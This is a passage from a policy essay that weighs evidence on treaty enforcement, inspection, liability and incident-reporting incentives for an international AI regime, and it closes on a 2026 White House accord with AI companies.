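The finding about enforcement has the same problem. Governments may accept a court or fines mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding a court to an AI treaty that a government meant to break would have less effect than average, and the government might simply refuse to join.

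The study also suggests that treaties work less well as more countries take part in the negotiations, perhaps because the text gets weaker as more governments have to accept it. Treaties from economic organisations, such as the World Trade Organization, had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. These findings seem to favour negotiating limits on AI in a small group rather than at the UN. But economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, so the subject of the treaties may explain part of the difference.

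The researchers left out treaties between only two countries, so their evidence would not cover a bilateral agreement on AI. This is the biggest gap for a regime that begins with the United States and China.

### Can enforcement work without inspection?

Llerena accepts that enforcement matters but does not think the other mechanisms are useless. He argues that even if transparency, oversight and complaints achieve little by themselves, they may still be necessary for enforcement, especially since harmful use of a public model is extremely hard to trace to a particular person or organisation.

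Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control supports Llerena's argument, because in the model better inspection deters cheating only if cheaters who are caught lose something. A researcher who studied many treaties with inspections but no penalties would find no benefit from inspection, even if penalties never worked without it. Testing Llerena's argument would require comparing treaties that have both with treaties that have only penalties. Poirier and Hoffman give a result for each mechanism separately, which can't settle whether the argument is right.

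The study's category of oversight is also very broad, covering bodies that set standards and review how countries carry them out. It includes committees that read a government's report on its prisons, which have little in common with an inspector who can enter a data centre within 24 hours. We can learn little about such inspections from a weak average result for committees of this kind.

Llerena adds that his definitions differ slightly from the study's, so its results may not apply to his proposal. This is a weaker reply, because the differences are small and he relies on the same study when he argues for enforcement. But definitions affect what counts as a success for enforcement. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the study's published plan, listed "naming and shaming" as a possible enforcement mechanism, along with fines and legal penalties. The study's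 final definition requires a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other authority. Llerena's control board, which would mostly pressure governments through publicity, fits the earlier definition better.

### Llerena's eleven treaties

Llerena chose his models by checking eleven treaties for characteristics he wanted in an AI regime. He asked whether each treaty governs something with both harmful and beneficial uses, sorts it into tiers of risk and provides safety measures. He also looked for decisions based on expert knowledge, rules that can change quickly, enforcement mechanisms and evidence that the treaty has worked as intended.

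All eleven treaties provide safety measures, and nine involve experts and other interested groups, so these two tests do little to distinguish them. But Llerena finds that only one, the 1961 drug convention, can change its rules rapidly, and even that convention took years to bring two synthetic opioids under control.

The 1961 drug convention has every design feature on Llerena's list, which helps to explain why he borrows so much from it. But his survey contains no evidence about whether it works. Hoffman's pooled results cover only three of the eleven treaties, other studies cover two more, and none of these five is among the three drug treaties. Llerena therefore took his procedure for classifying dangerous models from treaties whose design looks suitable but whose effects his survey does not cover.

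The five treaties with some evidence are these:

| Treaty | Has an enforcement mechanism, by Llerena's count | Intended effects in the meta-analysis | Intended effects in other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | Yes | No |
| CITES, on endangered species | Yes | Yes | One yes, one no |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | No |
| Montreal Protocol, on the ozone layer | Yes | No result | Yes |
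| Basel Convention, on hazardous waste | Yes, but a state may refuse to take part | No result | No, in two studies |

The five treaties show a slight pattern in favour of enforcement, but they are far too few to establish it, and changing one entry could remove it. Llerena marks the Non-Proliferation Treaty as having no enforcement mechanism. But the definition he uses includes sanctions by an authority that the treaty didn't create, and the Security Council has imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. If he had counted these, the treaty would count as having enforcement, and it worked according to the meta-analysis but not according to other research. The CITES entry is also generous, because disputes go to arbitration only if both sides agree.

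The choice of treaties probably matters more than any single entry. Five of the eleven protect wildlife or the environment. In Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*, researchers Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater describe most global environmental treaties as ineffective, with many meetings and decisions but little effect on the world. None of the eleven is a trade or finance treaty in the usual sense, although these are the only kind that consistently worked in the study Llerena cites.

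He had a reason for leaving them out, since his list favours treaties on dangerous goods. Trade treaties may also succeed for reasons that don't apply to AI limits. Members usually gain from keeping a trade agreement, and if one raises tariffs illegally, the others can raise theirs in return. If one country broke a limit on training AI, the others would increase the danger by breaking it too, so they would need a different response, such as the ban on selling it chips that MAGIC and Forethought propose.

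### Five security agreements

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines fewer agreements in more depth. It covers the purpose, powers and governance of five agreements, and what happened when a state was suspected of breaking them. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons send inspectors. The START treaties let the United States and Russia check each other's nuclear arsenals. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates controls on exports of arms and dual-use technology. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process.

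Wasil and colleagues conclude that robust verification will probably be the foundation of any AI agreement. They point out that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while bound by a convention that relied on states' own reports, and that defectors revealed the program.

Their account of Iran complicates the case for inspectors. Iran began secret nuclear work in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed it in 2002. Inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. In both countries, people with inside knowledge revealed the programme. Whistleblower protection therefore belongs among the necessary features, although drafters often treat it as an extra. It also costs much less than monitoring every data centre.

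Iran's later experience illustrates that a penalty gives a state little reason to comply if the state expects to suffer it anyway. The IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and closer inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors confirmed that it was complying, but the United States withdrew from the deal in 2018 and later restored its own sanctions. Iran then gradually stopped keeping to the limits.

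The START treaties worked without any outside authority. Under the first, American and Russian inspectors kept a permanent watch on some of each other's facilities, and a joint commission settled disputes by consensus. Neither country could fine the other, but each knew that if it stopped complying, the other could too. This is evidence that a treaty doesn't always need a court or a sanctions committee. But the arrangement was vulnerable when relations worsened. Russia halted inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February because of Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but each lost much of its ability to check whether the other did.

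The Wassenaar Arrangement is more relevant to how rules are updated. Its members decide by consensus, and Russia has been accused of blocking changes to the list of controlled exports. The MIRI draft would have a similar problem, because permanent changes to its thresholds need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either country could veto an update if it benefited from the outdated rule.

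Wasil and colleagues also find that agreements attract members by sharing benefits, such as help with peaceful nuclear energy or chemistry, and give extra influence to technically advanced states. This fairly describes how the organisations work, but the cases can't show that either feature is necessary. To show that, the researchers would have needed to study agreements that failed because they lacked the feature.

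The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, so comparing it with treaties that do helps to assess the conclusion about verification. But the convention also lacked much else. Llerena notes that it had no body resembling a secretariat until 2006, more than 30 years after states widely ratified it. Nobody can tell from this one convention whether it failed because it lacked inspectors, staff or penalties. Serious violations also occurred under the two organisations that do have inspectors. Syria, for example, used chemical weapons while it was a member of the treaty that bans them.

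A different choice of cases could therefore produce a different list of necessary features. Evidence from the multilateral treaties in the meta-analysis supports formal enforcement, while the example of START suggests that two rivals can manage without it for years. All this evidence is compatible with the more modest claim that a regime needs some way to discover violations and some consequence that a violator would rather avoid. It is less clear that the consequence has to come from an international court, or that independent experts and benefit-sharing are essential. The record provides almost no evidence about appeals, because none of these researchers compared treaties with and without them. The case for appeals has to rest on other evidence, such as the Kadi rulings.

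### How a treaty reaches a company

Most treaties bind states, but private companies train most of the leading AI models. In many countries, including Britain, a treaty has no effect on a company until parliament passes a law. A treaty therefore usually has to require each state to legislate and must hold the state responsible if it doesn't.

Llerena finds several precedents for an AI treaty in the drug conventions. The 1971 convention requires states to inspect manufacturers, exporters and distributors. The 1961 convention requires licence holders to have adequate qualifications, and an AI treaty could extend this requirement to people who build high-risk models or work with advanced chips. He also proposes that companies keep their own records, so that governments have the information they need to report.

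*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that screening laws need to be similar everywhere because a country that doesn't make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders can become a safe haven for customers whom other sellers would refuse. An AI developer could similarly move its training to a country without a licensing law. The article also argues that states may not need a new treaty on DNA, since they could clarify that the Biological Weapons Convention and a Security Council resolution already require screening. It concedes that even this would be hard to agree on today.

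Criminal law is the strongest tool. The drug treaties require states to criminalise a list of intentional acts. The 1988 treaty on drug trafficking adds rules on jurisdiction, extradition, cooperation on evidence and the confiscation of profits, so that offenders can't escape by crossing a border. Llerena suggests that states could ban anyone without a licence and security clearance from using high-risk AI to design biological weapons, but urges caution about which other acts to criminalise.

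The word "intentional" limits how far these precedents help. A terrorist who designs a virus does so intentionally, but engineers who lose control of a model almost certainly don't intend to lose it. A law that closely followed the drug treaties would therefore cover misuse but miss most cases of loss of control. Legislators could partly solve this by punishing earlier, deliberate acts, such as starting a large training run without a licence or switching off required monitoring.

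Civil liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes, doesn't require proof of intent. A 2010 supplement to the Cartagena Protocol, which covers genetically modified organisms, requires whoever controls an organism to tell the national authority about any damage. Both parties must then evaluate the damage and respond. Llerena wants at least these duties for high-risk AI. He also acknowledges that the cause of some harms would be hard to prove, for example if a company published a model's weights and an unknown person fine-tuned them into something dangerous.

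A second difficulty with liability is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but a company with $100 billion in assets has an expected loss of only $100 million. Society would gain from a $1 billion precaution that removed the risk, but the company would refuse to pay for it. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, though probably no insurer could cover the full sum. Liability is therefore better suited to smaller accidents, and the largest risks need rules that apply before training starts.

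All these tools depend on the company's own government. If that government declines to prosecute, perhaps because the company is important to the economy or because the government wants the model for itself, the treaty lets other states act only against the government.

### Penalties and honest reports

Penalties that discourage carelessness can also deter people from admitting to it. Aviation regulators faced this problem in the 1970s. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood an instruction, flew too low and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning anyone else. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

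The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. The space agency NASA has therefore collected the reports since 1976, and it removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned. The FAA waives the penalty for a violation if the person reported it within ten days, it was unintentional, it involved no crime or accident, and the person had committed no other violation in the previous five years.

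A simple model shows when an AI company would report an incident. Let F be the penalty if it reports, P the larger penalty if it hides the incident and gets caught, and d the chance of getting caught. Leaving aside conscience and reputation, the company reports when

F < dP.

If a company has a 10% chance of being caught hiding an incident and the penalty for hiding it is $500 million, the expected cost of hiding it is $50 million. Any larger penalty for companies that report will encourage them to stay silent. If inspections raise the chance of detection to 40%, the regime can charge a reporting company up to $200 million and still receive the report. Better inspection therefore reduces the trade-off between punishing companies and learning from them. Where inspection is poor, the regime may hear about many incidents only if it promises leniency.

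Aviation is an imperfect model for AI. There are thousands of flight crews, so removing names from a report protects its author, but an accident with a frontier model might be one that could have happened at only a handful of companies. Pilots also share the risk with their passengers and gain little from skipping safety steps, while a laboratory's managers may earn billions by releasing a model early. Leniency is much more appropriate for an engineer who made an honest mistake than for a company that ignored repeated warnings.

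A regime could protect employees fully but protect companies only under certain conditions. A company would get a lower penalty if it reported an accidental incident within, say, ten days of finding it. OpenAI would have missed that deadline in the Medicare case. Separate staff would receive the reports and keep them from the officials who impose penalties, unless there was an immediate danger or evidence of a deliberate violation. Llerena proposes compulsory reports of harm and penalties for developers but doesn't discuss how the penalties might affect the reports.

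### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to supervise AI, according to the Associated Press. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord and called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

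The accord includes outside auditing, as nearly all the treaty proposals do, but lacks the penalties that did best in the meta-analysis. If an auditor discovered that a company had trained a dangerous model without proper controls, the accord would not oblige the company to stop. It also gives other countries no right to complain, although their citizens face the same risks. In its favour, a company that expects no fine has less to lose by being candid with its auditor.

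The record of one voluntary code in another field is discouraging. In 2010 members of the World Health Organization adopted a code of practice on recruiting health workers from abroad, meant to protect poor countries from losing their doctors and nurses. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports that after four years, most of the people involved who were questioned in four rich countries saw no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code. A similar study after eleven months had found much the same. The article draws on earlier research that identified three things such agreements need: incentives that match the participants' own interests, institutions that promote compliance or penalise violations, and organised groups that press for action.

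The AI accord partly meets the first condition, since none of the six companies wants its own model to escape. But each also wants to release its next model before the others do, and that interest will be strongest when an auditor recommends a delay. The accord could still have some early effect. Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties had larger effects around the time of signing than after ratification, perhaps because negotiating itself changes how governments behave. If company boards respond the same way, they may tighten their controls in the first months, while journalists and politicians are paying attention.

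Governments could make parts of the accord binding without a treaty. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. If a company advertised that it followed the accord and then ignored its auditor, the commission might have a case. Congress could go further and make an independent audit a condition of training above a certain threshold. Other countries could require the same audit before allowing a model to be sold, so a company that broke its promise would lose customers there as well as prestige.
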